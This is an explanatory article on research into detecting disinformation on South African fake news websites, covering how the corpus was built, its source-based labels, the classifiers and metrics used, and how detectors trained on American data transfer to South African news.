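# Vukosi Marivate's research on detecting disinformation on South African news websites

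## South African fake news websites and the building of the corpus, 2016 to 2020

Vukosi Marivate is a professor of computer science at the University of Pretoria, where he holds the Absa chair of data science and leads a research group called Data Science for Social Impact. He works mainly on language technology for African languages. A 2026 World Economic Forum profile page, *Vukosi Marivate*, lists him as a member of the United Nations' independent scientific panel on AI. In 2021 he and Harm de Wet, of the university's computer science department, published a collection of articles from South African fake news websites. They used it to train programs that tell fake articles from real ones, and to test whether programs trained on mostly American material work on South African news. The results depend heavily on how they gathered the articles.

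### Terms and measures

Misinformation is false or inaccurate information, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone created or spread in order to deceive. A site owner who invents a story about a politician for advertising money produces disinformation, while a reader who believes the story and shares it spreads misinformation. Intent can't be determined from an article's text, so anyone building a dataset needs a proxy for it. De Wet and Marivate used the website an article came from.

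A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new texts into classes, here "fake" and "real". Its builders divide the labelled articles into training data and test data. The program adjusts itself on the training data until its outputs match the labels. The builders then run it on the test data, which was not used in training, and count how often its outputs agree with the labels, so a correct output counts as an error if the label is wrong.

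Suppose the test data hold 100 articles, 10 fake and 90 real, and a classifier flags 12 of them as fake. Eight of those 12 really are fake and four are real articles flagged by mistake. Two fakes have slipped through. Accuracy is the share of all articles that the classifier sorted correctly, here 94%, since it got 8 fakes and 86 real articles right. Precision is the share of flagged items that are right: 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of true cases found: 8 of 10, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

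F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / 1.47 ≈ 0.73

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers. A program that flagged all 100 articles would have perfect recall and a precision of 10%, and its F1 would be only 0.18.

A program that labels every article "real" would sort 90 of the 100 articles correctly. Its accuracy would be only four points below the working classifier's, but it would find no fakes, so its recall and F1 would both be zero. Accuracy therefore means little unless the reader also knows the size of the larger class.

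### The websites and why people ran them

Fake news websites were already a problem in South Africa a few months before the American election of 2016 made the term "fake news" widely known. In the week of that year's local government elections, a site called African News Updates falsely reported the arrest of two people with tens of thousands of ballot papers already marked for the African National Congress (ANC), the governing party. By the site's own count, the story had been read 38,468 times by the following afternoon, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Fake news websites fall foul of the IEC after marked ballot paper* (2016). The electoral commission opened a case with the police. In October the state's communications department warned the public about satirical sites that pass for credible news, in the South African Government's *Government advises public to guard against fake news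 websites*. The technology news site MyBroadband counted over one hundred known fake news sites in 2017, according to SMF News' *SA Elections 2019*.

The sites' owners mostly stayed anonymous. In *Fake it till you make it*, an overview from early 2017, Davis found bylines of journalists who did not exist. They were often white women, and one had a profile picture taken from a Pinterest board about bridal hair. Davis considered three possible motives. Some sites may have served a political campaign, and T1meslive, which traded on the name of the established TimesLive, may have meant to damage it. But the most likely motive was money. Mzansi Live quoted Davis advertising rates of up to almost R13,000 a month and sent evidence of 70,000 views a day.

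Some fake news websites were political. In 2017 News24, a large South African news site, traced several websites that pushed the slogan "white monopoly capital" to a web design and reputation management company in India. The sites mostly attacked newsrooms that were reporting on leaked emails about the Gupta family, as the Mail & Guardian's *Indian IT guru linked to fake WMC sites* (2017) describes. Still, the watchdog Media Monitoring Africa (2018) attributed the continued growth of fake news sites to advertising revenue.

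Fake news sites could earn advertising money with very little effort. A site owner signs up for AdSense, Google's advertising service for publishers, and adds a snippet of code to the site's pages. Google then automatically places adverts suited to each visitor and shares the revenue with the owner. Advertisers pay to reach an audience and may never learn which sites carried their adverts. In 2018 News24 and the fact-checking organisation Africa Check published a three-month investigation of this trade. They found adverts for Mercedes-Benz, Capitec and Absa, the bank after which Marivate's chair is named, on fake news sites. Several of the companies said they had not known, but Pursey (2018), in *Brands can, and should, ensure their ads don’t appear on fake news*, argued that advertisers could have prevented it.

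Mzansi Stories, later one of the sources of the corpus, was a fake news website. In 2018 a white man raped a black child at a restaurant in Pretoria. Mzansi Stories ran the news with a photograph of a black man and a stock picture of a white victim, and people shared it widely as proof of racism in the media. The site then published more fabrications, including a claim that the accused man's mother blamed witchcraft by black neighbours. That November, News24 traced the site to a 29-year-old employee of Unisa, the national distance-learning university. He had used privacy services to keep his name out of public domain registration records, but one of his domains expired and its registration details became visible. News24 confirmed the link through social media accounts.

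Daniel Friedman, who summarised News24's findings, says the operator's sites mixed blatantly invented stories with genuine news aggregated or copied from local outlets. Copying is easy, and the genuine news presumably lent the invented stories some credibility.

### Collecting the articles

De Wet and Marivate started with lists of suspected disinformation websites that News24 and MyBroadband had compiled through their own investigations. The researchers date these lists to 2018. De Wet and Marivate (2021), in *South African Disinformation [Fake News] Website Data*, the note that accompanies their public files, report that a number of the listed sites had since gone offline. They turned to the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages, and got partial snapshots and error messages.

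On the sites that remained, the researchers tried a scraper, a program that fetches web pages and extracts the text. It worked for only one source, and even there they had to remove stray JavaScript and duplicated paragraphs by hand. The other sites had too many adverts and broken pages, so they copied most of the articles manually, pasted them into flat files and cleaned them. If a page did not allow copying, they left the article out.

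*Emotionally driven fake news in South Africa* (Gagiano and Marivate, 2023), a later study of the same files, lists the five websites that remained after this process: search67.com, hinnews.com, sa-news.com, whatsappgroup.co.za and mzanzistories.com (the paper's spelling of the Mzansi Stories address). None of the sites that Davis wrote about in early 2017 is among them. The collection samples sites that were still online around 2020, so it omits those that had already closed, whether under pressure or not.

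Reporters and investigators have looked into all five:

- **search67.com and whatsappgroup.co.za.** The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a team that investigates online influence operations, linked both to one municipal official in Limpopo province. Daily Maverick's *EFF member from Makhado posed on Twitter as racist white woman* (2020) sets out the evidence, which included company records and shared advertising codes. A Twitter account in the name of an invented white woman posted racist provocations, and 61 of the 104 tweets that DFRLab collected from it linked to one of three websites, these two among them. The country's Human Rights Commission took the man to the Equality Court, as Nengovhela and van Zyl (2021), in *Makhado councillors race baiting hearing postponed*, reported.
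- **sa-news.com.** It belonged to a network of at least 143 domains registered to a single company. DFRLab's *South African man capitalizes off of racially charged disinformation* (2020) describes a section on an alleged genocide of white South Africans, and articles that the owner appeared to copy from other websites and edit to suit that story. He denied doing it for the money.
- **hinnews.com.** HINNews operated from Nigeria and mixed real and fake news, including a report that the politician Julius Malema had died of listeriosis. Google dropped it from its advertising network after News24 asked about it, according to the newspaper The Citizen.
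- **Mzansi Stories.** This is the site that News24 traced in 2018.

The real articles came by a much easier road. Media Monitoring Africa, which also runs the public complaints service Real411, supplied them already cleaned.

The finished South African corpus holds 807 fake articles, with a mean length of 376 words, and 1,614 real ones, with a mean length of 460. Because there are two real articles for every fake one, a program that labelled every article real would be 67% accurate on the whole corpus. The accuracy of any classifier trained on the corpus should be compared with that baseline.

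### What the labels record

De Wet and Marivate labelled articles by source, counting every article from a listed website as fake without checking each one individually. This shortcut is common and understandable, since verifying 807 stories would take a team of fact-checkers a long time. Media Monitoring Africa itself built a tool, KnowNews, that warns readers about whole websites. Africa Check's *South African deputy president David Mabuza did not say he likes dead* cites such a warning, though the fact-checkers also examined the article itself. When PolitiFact (2017) published a list of 330 American sites on which it had found fake stories, it cautioned that not every post on them was necessarily fake.

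Mzansi Stories and HINNews both published real news alongside invented stories. William Bird of Media Monitoring Africa told Davis that South African fake news sites generally do much the same, and that the country's real news is often bizarre enough to seem invented. Some of the 807 articles labelled "fake" are therefore probably true. A report that one of these sites copied from a newspaper could even appear in both halves of the corpus, with nearly the same wording but opposite labels.

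Wrong labels can give a program that only recognises the source websites a higher score than one that detects falsehood. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the articles labelled fake, about 81, were genuine reports. A perfect detector of falsehood would classify those 81 as true, and the scoring would count each as a miss, so its recall would be 90%. A program that had only learned to recognise the five websites would have a recall of 100%.

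The fake news websites are easy to recognise because there are only five of them, and each one's peculiarities recur under the same label. All the articles on search67.com carried a single author's name, which DFRLab suspected was a pseudonym. If a name like that stays in the text, a classifier can use it to identify the articles as fake. The largest of the five files in the public release makes up about half of the total size, so one site's peculiarities may have as much influence as those of the other four together. De Wet and Marivate cleaned the fake articles by hand from messy pages, while the real ones arrived clean from another organisation. A classifier could therefore also treat any remnants of the web pages left in the text as a sign that an article is fake.

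Subject matter raises the same difficulty. When Gagiano and Marivate grouped the fake articles by vocabulary, the articles in one group presented only certain races as victims of crime, which sounds much like what sa-news.com published. Those in another group rejected Western medicine in favour of traditional remedies and included frightening material about Covid-19. The fake articles carry publication dates, and a fair comparison needs real articles from the same months. If most of the real articles came from before 2020, the word "Covid" alone would mark a text as fake, even though newspapers used it constantly in 2020.

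Training a classifier on four of the websites and testing it on the fifth would help show how much of this it has picked up. A random split does not help, because it puts articles from every site into both the training and the test data. The check would be rough because the five sites differ so much in size, but it would be closer to the practical problem of classifying articles from a new site that nobody has listed yet. Without it, the safest reading of a high score on this corpus is that the classifier can recognise articles resembling those from these five websites. That is useful for warning readers about dubious sites, but it is a weaker ability than detecting false statements.

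### Archiving and release

De Wet and Marivate argue that disinformation websites need archiving while they are still online, and their own trouble with dead links and partial snapshots strongly supports this. The website African News Updates was empty minutes after a Mail & Guardian reporter spoke by phone to the man who had registered its domain. Two days later it was back with the false ballot story, now filed under "news politics satire" instead of "politics". Copies of the article saved before and after this change would give different evidence about whether its publisher meant to deceive. Investigators also need old copies because the evidence linking sites to their owners often consists of advertising codes and contact pages, which an owner can quickly delete.

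The two researchers put the fake half of the corpus on Zenodo, an open repository for research data, on 31 July 2021. Each record gives the publication date, title, text, link and name of the website, so the texts remain available even when the websites are not. The release leaves out the real half, so anyone training a classifier on the public files has to find real articles elsewhere. Gagiano and Marivate used AG News, a large public collection, and noted that its articles were international while the fake ones were South African. A classifier trained on that pairing could perform well just by using the names of South African places and politicians.

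## The classifiers of 2021 and the signs of fake news they found

In *Is it Fake?*, De Wet and Marivate (2021) trained two main classifiers on the South African corpus. One weighs words and ignores their order, while the other is a neural network that processes an article's words in order. Both were ordinary choices at the time, and much stronger language models have since replaced them.

The researchers gave both classifiers the text of each article but not its author or source. Because each article's label depends on its website, a classifier given the source would only have to learn five names. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) gives an extreme example from the second US dataset, one of two public collections of mostly American news that de Wet and Marivate used for comparison. Every article in it has a subject field, such as "worldnews" or "left-news", and no subject occurs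 in both the real and fake classes. A classifier given only this field scored a perfect F1 of 1.000.

A classifier can recognise a website by its writing habits even when the website's name is removed. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, trained a language model on another collection of articles labelled by source. It classified 97% of articles correctly when the training and test articles came from the same websites, but only 80% when the test websites were not in the training data.

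### Logistic regression on word weights

The simpler classifier first turns each article into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. The number is the word's TF-IDF weight, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. It is high for a word that appears often in this article but in few others. De Wet and Marivate used a software library whose documentation, scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer*, gives the default formula:

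TF-IDF = count in the article × (ln((1 + n) / (1 + d)) + 1)

Here n is the number of articles in the training data and d is the number of them that contain the word. Suppose there are 1,000 articles, of which 900 contain "said" and nine contain "witchcraft". For an article that uses each word twice, the weights are:

- said: 2 × (ln(1,001 / 901) + 1) ≈ 2.2
- witchcraft: 2 × (ln(1,001 / 10) + 1) ≈ 11.2

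The library then scales every article's list to the same overall size, so that a long article does not get higher numbers just for being long.

Logistic regression gives each word a coefficient, which is positive if the word is evidence that an article is fake and negative if it is evidence that the article is real. It multiplies each TF-IDF weight x by the word's coefficient w, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total z into a probability:

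z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

P(fake) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 1.5 gives about 82%. Training finds the coefficients that make the known labels as probable as possible. If the vocabulary consists of single words, the classifier cannot distinguish "the police denied that the minister lied" from "the minister denied that the police lied". It can detect vocabulary and tone but cannot check whether a claim is true.

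### The neural network

The second classifier reads the first 500 words of an article. That is more than the average length of either kind, so it gets to see many articles whole. The text passes through these stages:

1. **Word embeddings.** Word2Vec, a method from 2013, represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar contexts. De Wet and Marivate kept these lists fixed during training, which left the network fewer numbers to learn from a small corpus.
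2. **Dropout.** During training, this layer randomly sets some of the numbers to zero. The network then can't rely too heavily on any one of them, which makes it harder to memorise individual articles.
3. **Convolution and pooling.** The convolution slides a small window along the text and looks for patterns in a few neighbouring words. Pooling condenses neighbouring results into one, usually by keeping the highest, and so shortens the sequence.
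4. **Two LSTM layers.** An LSTM (long short-term memory) layer goes through the sequence in order and keeps a running memory. At each step it computes: new memory = f × old memory + i × new content. The network works out f and i, both between 0 and 1, from the current input and its own previous output. If f stays close to 1, something in the opening paragraph can still affect the result at the end.
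5. **Three dense layers.** These combine the LSTM's output into a single verdict, fake or real.

Unlike logistic regression, the network can take word order into account, but it has to learn to do so from examples, and the whole corpus has only 2,421.

### Adding articles by swapping synonyms

De Wet and Marivate therefore also tried augmentation, which makes altered copies of the training articles. A program replaces some words in each copy with synonyms from WordNet, an English database that groups words by meaning. For example, "The minister bought a car" might become "The minister purchased a car". Each copy keeps the original's label.

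Marivate had studied the method before, in *Improving short text classification through global augmentation methods* (Marivate and Sefara, 2019). The paper describes a program that replaces randomly chosen verbs and nouns. It draws the number of replacements from a geometric distribution, so that half of the copies have one word changed, a quarter have two and an eighth have three. The copies reduced the error rate on short news items, but making more of them hardly helped. Going from five copies to ten lowered the error rate from 18.2% to 18.1%, while starting with ten times as much original text lowered it to 12.1%.

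Those news items averaged only 31 words. In a fake article of 376 words, one or two synonyms change almost nothing, so if the 2021 study used similar settings, its copies were close to duplicates.

### Results on South African articles

These are the accuracies of classifiers that de Wet and Marivate trained and tested on the South African corpus:

| Classifier | Training articles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
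| Logistic regression | Equal numbers of fake and real | 0.824 |
| LSTM | Equal numbers of fake and real | 0.52 |
| LSTM | More real than fake | 0.755 |
| LSTM with augmentation | More real than fake | 0.845 |

The LSTM trained on equal numbers of real and fake articles learned nothing useful. It did not correctly identify any real articles, so it must have labelled all of them fake, and it scored 0.52 only because about half of the test articles were fake.

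With more real articles, the LSTM reached 0.755, only nine points above the 0.667 that always answering "real" would score on the full corpus. Logistic regression beat its baseline of about 0.5 by 32 points.

With augmentation, the LSTM reached an accuracy of 0.845, the highest of the four. Its lead over logistic regression is doubtful, partly because the baseline is again higher for the LSTM. The gap is also smaller on F1, at 0.833 against 0.824, and the 0.833 is an average of the two classes' F1 scores that gives more weight to the larger class. The plain average is 0.818, slightly below logistic regression.

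The test set was also small. If the researchers held out a fifth of a balanced corpus, they tested logistic regression on about 323 articles, and its accuracy of 0.824 would have a margin of error of about four points. The LSTM's two-point lead is well within that margin.

De Wet and Marivate also do not say whether they kept the augmented copies out of the test data. If an article was in the training data and its near-duplicate in the test data, the network could classify the copy correctly because it had memorised the original. Verma measured a similar effect in the second US dataset, where 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data. Removing the duplicates lowered F1 by only 0.7 points, but that classifier already scored above 0.99, so memorising could not have raised its score much. The South African LSTM misclassified a quarter of its test articles before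 augmentation, so memorising could have inflated its score much more.

The table does not show that the neural network was better than logistic regression, whose result of 0.824 is more trustworthy and came from a much simpler model.

The score is also fairly modest, which may be a sign of a good corpus. Verma's logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.933 on the second US dataset with only 543 training articles, probably fewer than de Wet and Marivate had. The US dataset is easy to classify because nearly all of its real articles are Reuters copy, which has a uniform house style. The two halves of the South African corpus are evidently harder to tell apart, perhaps partly because the fake sites also carried copied genuine news.

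### A mislabelled column

In the results table of *Is it Fake?*, the "per class accuracy" column gives F1 scores for each class in the logistic regression rows. Per-class accuracy would normally mean the share of fake articles, and the share of real ones, that the classifier sorted correctly.

For the South African test the two values are 0.831 and 0.816. Their average is 0.8235, which matches the reported F1 of 0.824. If they are F1 scores, they also determine the accuracy. Let e be the share of all test articles that the classifier got wrong. From the definition of F1, the correctly sorted articles of a class with score F make up a share e × F / (2 × (1 − F)) of the test data. The errors and the correct articles of both classes must add up to 1:

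e × (1 + 0.831 / 0.338 + 0.816 / 0.368) = 1

This gives e ≈ 0.176 and an accuracy of 0.824, exactly as reported.

That row would also fit the column's heading, because when the classes are equal in size, the per-class accuracies average to the overall accuracy. The two readings give different values for the failed LSTM. It called practically everything fake, so its accuracy on fake articles would be close to 1, but its F1 for them would be only about 0.68, since nearly half of the articles it flagged were real. The printed row fits the F1 reading, as do the rows for tests across countries. The two measures differ little for a balanced classifier but can differ widely for one that strongly favours one class.

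### Which words gave the articles away

De Wet and Marivate also wanted to know what the classifiers had picked up on. One of their tools was LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, developed to explain individual verdicts of any classifier. LIME makes many copies of one article, deletes random words from each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then looks for a simple model, with one coefficient per word and only a few words allowed, that comes close to the classifier's outputs. It does so by minimising this sum over all the copies:

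Σ closeness to the original × (classifier's output − simple model's output)²

LIME highlights the words with the largest coefficients. If deleting "shocking" usually lowers the probability that an article is fake, "shocking" gets a high coefficient.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed why this is worth doing. Their classifier sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy, but they found with LIME that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. In the training data, 99% of the messages containing "Posting" were in the atheism class.

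LIME relies on randomly altered copies of an article, so two runs on the same article can highlight somewhat different words. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this uncertainty. De Wet and Marivate's other tool avoids the sampling by using weights extracted from the trained LSTM to highlight words. But the later layers of the network recombine the LSTM's output, so a word with a high weight may still have little effect on the classification.

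De Wet and Marivate concluded from the highlighted words that South African fake news tends to contain exaggeration, repetition and opinion, and that it uses racial terms and curse words. They also saw the classifiers mislabel real articles written in simple language.

Exaggeration and opinion are plausible signs of fake news anywhere. The racial terms may be more specific to these five websites, since investigators had linked several of them to racial provocation. Newspapers that report on racism also use many of the same words. The classifiers' mistakes with simple language are worrying in a country with twelve official languages, where many people read English as a second or third language. An outlet that writes plainly for these readers could be wrongly flagged more often than one that uses more complex English.

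Highlighted words may also show only a small part of what a classifier uses. In the second US dataset, Verma found that the strongest evidence for real news included "said" and the names of weekdays, while the strongest evidence for fake news included "video" and "getty", from the photo agency's credit line. After Verma deleted the 1,000 most influential words, F1 fell only from 0.981 to 0.926, because the classifier had learned a style of publishing from small differences in the use of thousands of words. The same could be true of the South African classifiers, in which case even a careful list of signs would be incomplete.

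LIME explains only one article at a time, and reading hundreds of explanations is impractical. In the master's dissertation *Interpretable machine learning in natural language processing for misinformation data*, which Marivate supervised, Nkalashe (2022) tried to choose the articles more systematically. Nkalashe compared four methods for picking a small set of representative examples, applied LIME and word analysis to the two best sets, and looked for patterns specific to South African disinformation.

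### Measuring emotion

Gagiano and Marivate returned to the same fake articles in 2023 to ask whether their tone was unusually emotional. They started from VADER, a list of words scored by how positive or negative they are. "Great" scores 0.62 and "lack" scores −0.32. They then trained a logistic regression to separate the fake articles from real ones, and used each word's coefficient to measure how strongly it points to fake news. They combined the two values into what they called the word's "expected emotion", by analogy with an expected value in statistics. They added up these scores over each article, and separately added up the plain VADER scores, ignoring their signs.

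The average fake article scored about ten times as high as the average real one on both measures. Gagiano and Marivate concluded that South African fake news has an exaggerated emotional tone.

Article length could explain the whole difference, because the scores are sums and longer texts get higher ones. The real articles came from AG News, whose usual four-category version contains only titles and short descriptions, as *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) explains. Gagiano and Marivate's data had the same four categories. If the real articles averaged 31 words, as Marivate and Sefara reported for AG News, a fake article of 376 words would be about twelve times as long. With the same share of emotional words, it would also score about twelve times as high on the plain VADER measure. Gagiano and Marivate print a pair of sports articles as an example. The fake one has 14 emotional words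 and the real one has four, but this comparison means little without the lengths of the two texts.

The "expected emotion" score is also partly circular. It gives extra weight to words typical of the fake articles in this dataset, so those articles are likely to score higher. The real articles also differ from the fake ones in country and source as well as in truth. Gagiano and Marivate partly concede this and suggest adding real and fake news from Britain and the United States in future work. Dividing each score by the number of words and using real South African articles would have made the test much better.

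Their other analysis compared the fake articles with each other. They used K-means, a method that sorts texts into a chosen number of groups with similar vocabulary, and settled on eight clusters after trying up to 25. Most of the articles fell into one catch-all cluster with no obvious slant. Some other clusters had clear themes, such as race and crime or traditional medicine. A pretrained language model then classified each article's emotion as anger, fear, joy, love, sadness or surprise. Anger dominated overall and was especially strong in the cluster on race and crime, while the articles in the medicine cluster showed a mix of anger, fear and sadness.

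This result does not depend on AG News, and it fits what de Wet and Marivate saw in the highlighted words. But Gagiano and Marivate give no such profile for real South African news, which may well sound angry too when it covers crime and corruption.

All of these signs come from articles that people wrote or copied by around 2020. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, rewrite ten true South African news articles with false claims while keeping each article's tone and length. Then 89 people, 56 of them South African, rated all twenty articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The fakes averaged 3.37 and the true articles 3.27.

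The fake articles were more negative in sentiment, but this did not make readers suspicious. Among participants from outside South Africa, writing quality was a factor in 27% of the wrong judgements and 22% of the right ones. The sample was small and mostly young, and the study tested people instead of classifiers. Still, a publisher who can have an article rewritten in the newspaper's own tone can now publish fake news without the exaggeration, repetition and cursing that de Wet and Marivate found.

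## Training in one country and testing in another, 2021 to 2023

By 2021 anyone could download large collections of American fake and real news for free, but de Wet and Marivate argue that detectors trained on them miss South African fake news. South Africans write a different English and mix languages within one text (code-switching), and their fake news concerns other people and events. De Wet and Marivate also suspect that the foreign training data have too little variety for a classifier to learn much about fake news in general.

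These reasons are plausible, given how a classifier works. Logistic regression has no coefficient for a word that never occurred in its training data, so the word has no effect on the classification. A classifier trained on American data would probably have no coefficient for "bakkie", the South African word for a pickup truck, or for most isiZulu words. It might have the wrong coefficient for "robot", which in South Africa can also mean a traffic light.

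The foreign data in the 2021 tests were American. British data come up only in 2023, when Gagiano and Marivate suggested adding them in future work, so these studies don't show how well a detector trained on British data would do.

### The American datasets

The first US dataset goes back to McIntire (2017), a journalist and data scientist, who describes in *Machine Learning Finds “Fake News” with 88% Accuracy* taking the fake half from a collection on Kaggle, a platform for sharing data. The collection's page, *Getting Real About Fake News*, describes 12,999 posts from 244 websites over 30 days. The websites were on the blacklist of a browser extension called BS Detector. The labels were again based on the source, and the compiler warned users not to take them for the truth. McIntire found an article from The Intercept, a reputable outlet, among the fakes.

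McIntire collected the real articles from news organisations such as the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg, NPR and the Guardian. The Guardian is British, so the dataset is not purely American. De Wet and Marivate used a version with a little over 6,000 articles, about half of them fake.

McIntire trained a simple classifier on the data and got an accuracy of 91.7%, but he did not fully trust the result. The words most typical of the fake articles included "Share", "Posted" and "html", which were left over from web pages. Seven of the twenty words most typical of the real articles were politicians' names.

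The second US dataset is much larger, with 21,417 real and 23,481 fake articles. All the real articles come from Reuters and the fake ones from various unreliable websites, according to Cultural Cartography's *corpus isot fake news*, which documents a slightly trimmed copy of the dataset. Verma found the name "Reuters" in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A program that labelled articles real only if they mentioned Reuters would sort about 99.6% of the dataset correctly. The same program would label most of what South African newspapers write as fake.

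### Results across countries

These are the accuracies of logistic regression on the South African corpus and the first US dataset:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| American articles | American articles | 0.919 |
| American articles | South African articles | 0.559 |
| South African articles | South African articles | 0.824 |
| South African articles | American articles | 0.604 |

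Both classifiers did far worse on news from another country than on news from the country whose articles they were trained on. The accuracies understate the problem, because most of the errors were fake articles that the classifiers labelled as real.

For the American classifier on South African articles, de Wet and Marivate report an F1 of only 0.260 for the fake class. It got a share of 0.441 of the articles wrong, so the same formula that recovers accuracy from F1 scores gives the share of all test articles that were fakes it caught:

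0.441 × 0.260 / (2 × (1 − 0.260)) ≈ 0.077

If half of the test articles were fake, the classifier flagged about 15% of the fakes and 4% of the real articles, so it rarely flagged anything but did better than chance. If the researchers tested it on the whole corpus, where a third of the articles are fake, it flagged about 23% of the fakes and 28% of the real articles, which is worse than chance. The first case is more likely, because the same-country test of logistic regression also used equal numbers of real and fake articles.

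The printed scores imply that the classifier trained on South African news, if given 100 fake and 100 real American articles, would catch about 30 of the fakes and pass about 90 of the real ones, an accuracy of about 60%. About three quarters of the articles it flagged as fake would be fake, but it would miss about 70 others.

McIntire's list of words suggests one reason why the American classifier missed so many fakes. It may have learned to recognise them partly by words like "Share" and "html", which would have been rare in the South African articles because de Wet and Marivate had cleaned those by hand.

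Another possible reason is the threshold. A classifier normally flags an article when the probability of "fake" exceeds 50%. If unfamiliar vocabulary lowers that probability for all articles, many fakes will fall just under 50% while still scoring higher than most real articles. Verma saw a similar effect after training a classifier on some subjects in the second US dataset and testing it on others. F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807, but the best possible threshold would have raised it to 0.889. We can't tell from accuracy and F1 at a single threshold how much of the South African drop had this cause. If much of it did, a small set of labelled local articles would be enough to fix it.

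The LSTM's results are harder to use because at least one of the printed figures must be wrong. When the model is trained on the first US dataset and tested on South African articles, its printed accuracy is 0.706, well above logistic regression's 0.559, but the F1 scores in the same row imply an accuracy of 0.50. Even 0.706 would be only four percentage points better than labelling every article in the corpus real.

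The two F1 scores for the LSTM trained on the second US dataset are impossible if one third of the test articles were fake, unless the "fake" and "real" scores were swapped. We therefore can't tell from them which class the network favoured. The evidence for poor transfer comes mainly from logistic regression.

### Pooling the two countries' articles

De Wet and Marivate also trained a classifier on South African and American articles together, to make the training data more varied. Its accuracy was 0.884, compared with 0.824 and 0.845 for the best classifiers trained only on South African articles. This is weak evidence that American data help, because about 72% of the pooled articles are American, and those are easier to classify.

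Separate classifiers for each country, each trained on that country's data, would average about 0.93 on the same mix. Even two logistic regressions would get 0.72 × 0.919 + 0.28 × 0.824 ≈ 0.892. Pooling therefore seems to have lowered accuracy slightly, but it produced a single classifier that handles both countries.

South African users need to know how accurate the pooled classifier was on South African articles alone. If the test data had the same mix of articles as the training data, and the classifier got 91.9% of the American articles right, as logistic regression did when trained and tested on American articles, it would have got about 79% of the South African ones right. That is lower than the accuracy without any American training data.

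### Is the country the cause?

De Wet and Marivate report that a classifier trained on one US dataset also did poorly on the other. Both datasets are in English, mostly about American politics, and from roughly the same years, so differences between countries can't fully explain why a classifier does poorly on a new dataset.

The simplest alternative explanation is that the classifiers learned to recognise publishers. A classifier that identifies real news by Reuters' house style cannot be expected to work on the New York Times, let alone on a South African newspaper. Zhou and colleagues' result on unfamiliar websites is consistent with this explanation, as is the last test in Verma's 2026 audit. That test applied classifiers trained on the second US dataset to LIAR, a collection of short American political statements that PolitiFact had checked individually. Given one false and one true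 statement, the classifiers scored the false one higher only 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None was as accurate as labelling every statement true.

Verma concedes a weakness in this test. The statements average 18 words and the training articles 415, so the test changed the kind of text as well as the sources. It still shows how badly transfer can fail even when the training and test data both come from the United States.

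A more powerful model does not necessarily generalise better. Verma also trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, which beat the simple classifier on data like that used in training, with an F1 of 0.999 against 0.991. On unfamiliar subjects, with the share of fakes held constant, DistilBERT's F1 fell to 0.689, while the simple classifier's fell only to 0.943. DistilBERT had apparently learned the publishers' style more thoroughly.

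Pretraining may still help in other cases. *BanglaMamba* (2026) tested three models on a Bangla fake news dataset that was not in their training data. The one pretrained on a large amount of Bangla text reached an F1 of 0.78 for fake news, while two models trained from scratch got 0.68 and 0.46. The models also differed in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

Large language models offer a way around the problem because a user can ask one to judge an article without first training it on a dataset of labelled articles, so it has no chance to learn that dataset's publishers. *PCoT* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Lucas and colleagues that such models do better than BERT, an older language model, on unfamiliar disinformation datasets. In *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains*, Yang (2026) combined a large language model's analysis of the news with data on how users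 engage with it. The system outperformed earlier methods on subjects that were not in its training data, though Yang notes that using these models effectively is not straightforward.

None of this rules out an effect of country. To measure it, researchers could test an American classifier on American articles from new publishers and on South African articles from the same months. Any extra drop in performance on the South African articles would be better evidence for the reasons that de Wet and Marivate give. The first US dataset is too old for this test because its real articles are from 2015 and 2016.

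### Reddit posts and Real411 complaints

Marivate returned to the question with two colleagues in *Multimodal Misinformation Detection in a South African Social Media Environment* (De Jager, Marivate and Modupe, 2023), this time using social media posts. They frame it in terms of concept drift, a change over time in the relationship between a classifier's input and the correct label. For example, a classifier trained before the pandemic may struggle with rumours about Covid-19. They extend the idea from time to place, and expect a classifier to struggle in a new country too.

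De Jager and colleagues took their foreign data, 5,997 posts, from Fakeddit, a dataset built from Reddit. Their local data came from Real411, where the public can report suspected misinformation on WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, and a committee assesses each complaint. They used 378 true items and 341 items of misinformation. They call the local data South Africa's first misinformation dataset, although Marivate had co-released the fake articles two years earlier.

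Real411's labels have an important advantage over those of the 2021 corpus because the committee judges individual items instead of whole websites, so a classifier can't score well just by recognising five publishers. If the true items are also posts that somebody found suspicious enough to report, they are probably harder to tell from the false ones than ordinary news would be.

The researchers compared five classifiers. Two were simple word-based methods, naive Bayes and logistic regression. BERT processed only the text and ResNet, an image-recognition network, only the picture. The fifth, their own design, joined BERT's 768 numbers for the text to ResNet's 2,048 for the image and passed them all to a small network for the verdict. They trained each classifier on Reddit posts, on 646 Real411 items, or on both, and tested it on other Real411 items. These are the F1 scores:

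| Classifier | Reddit only | Both | Real411 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| BERT (text) | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ResNet (image) | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Text and image | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Training on local data improved the two best classifiers, BERT by 24 points and the text-and-image classifier by 35, although the local training set was only about a ninth the size of the Reddit one. Adding the Reddit posts to the local items did not improve BERT further.

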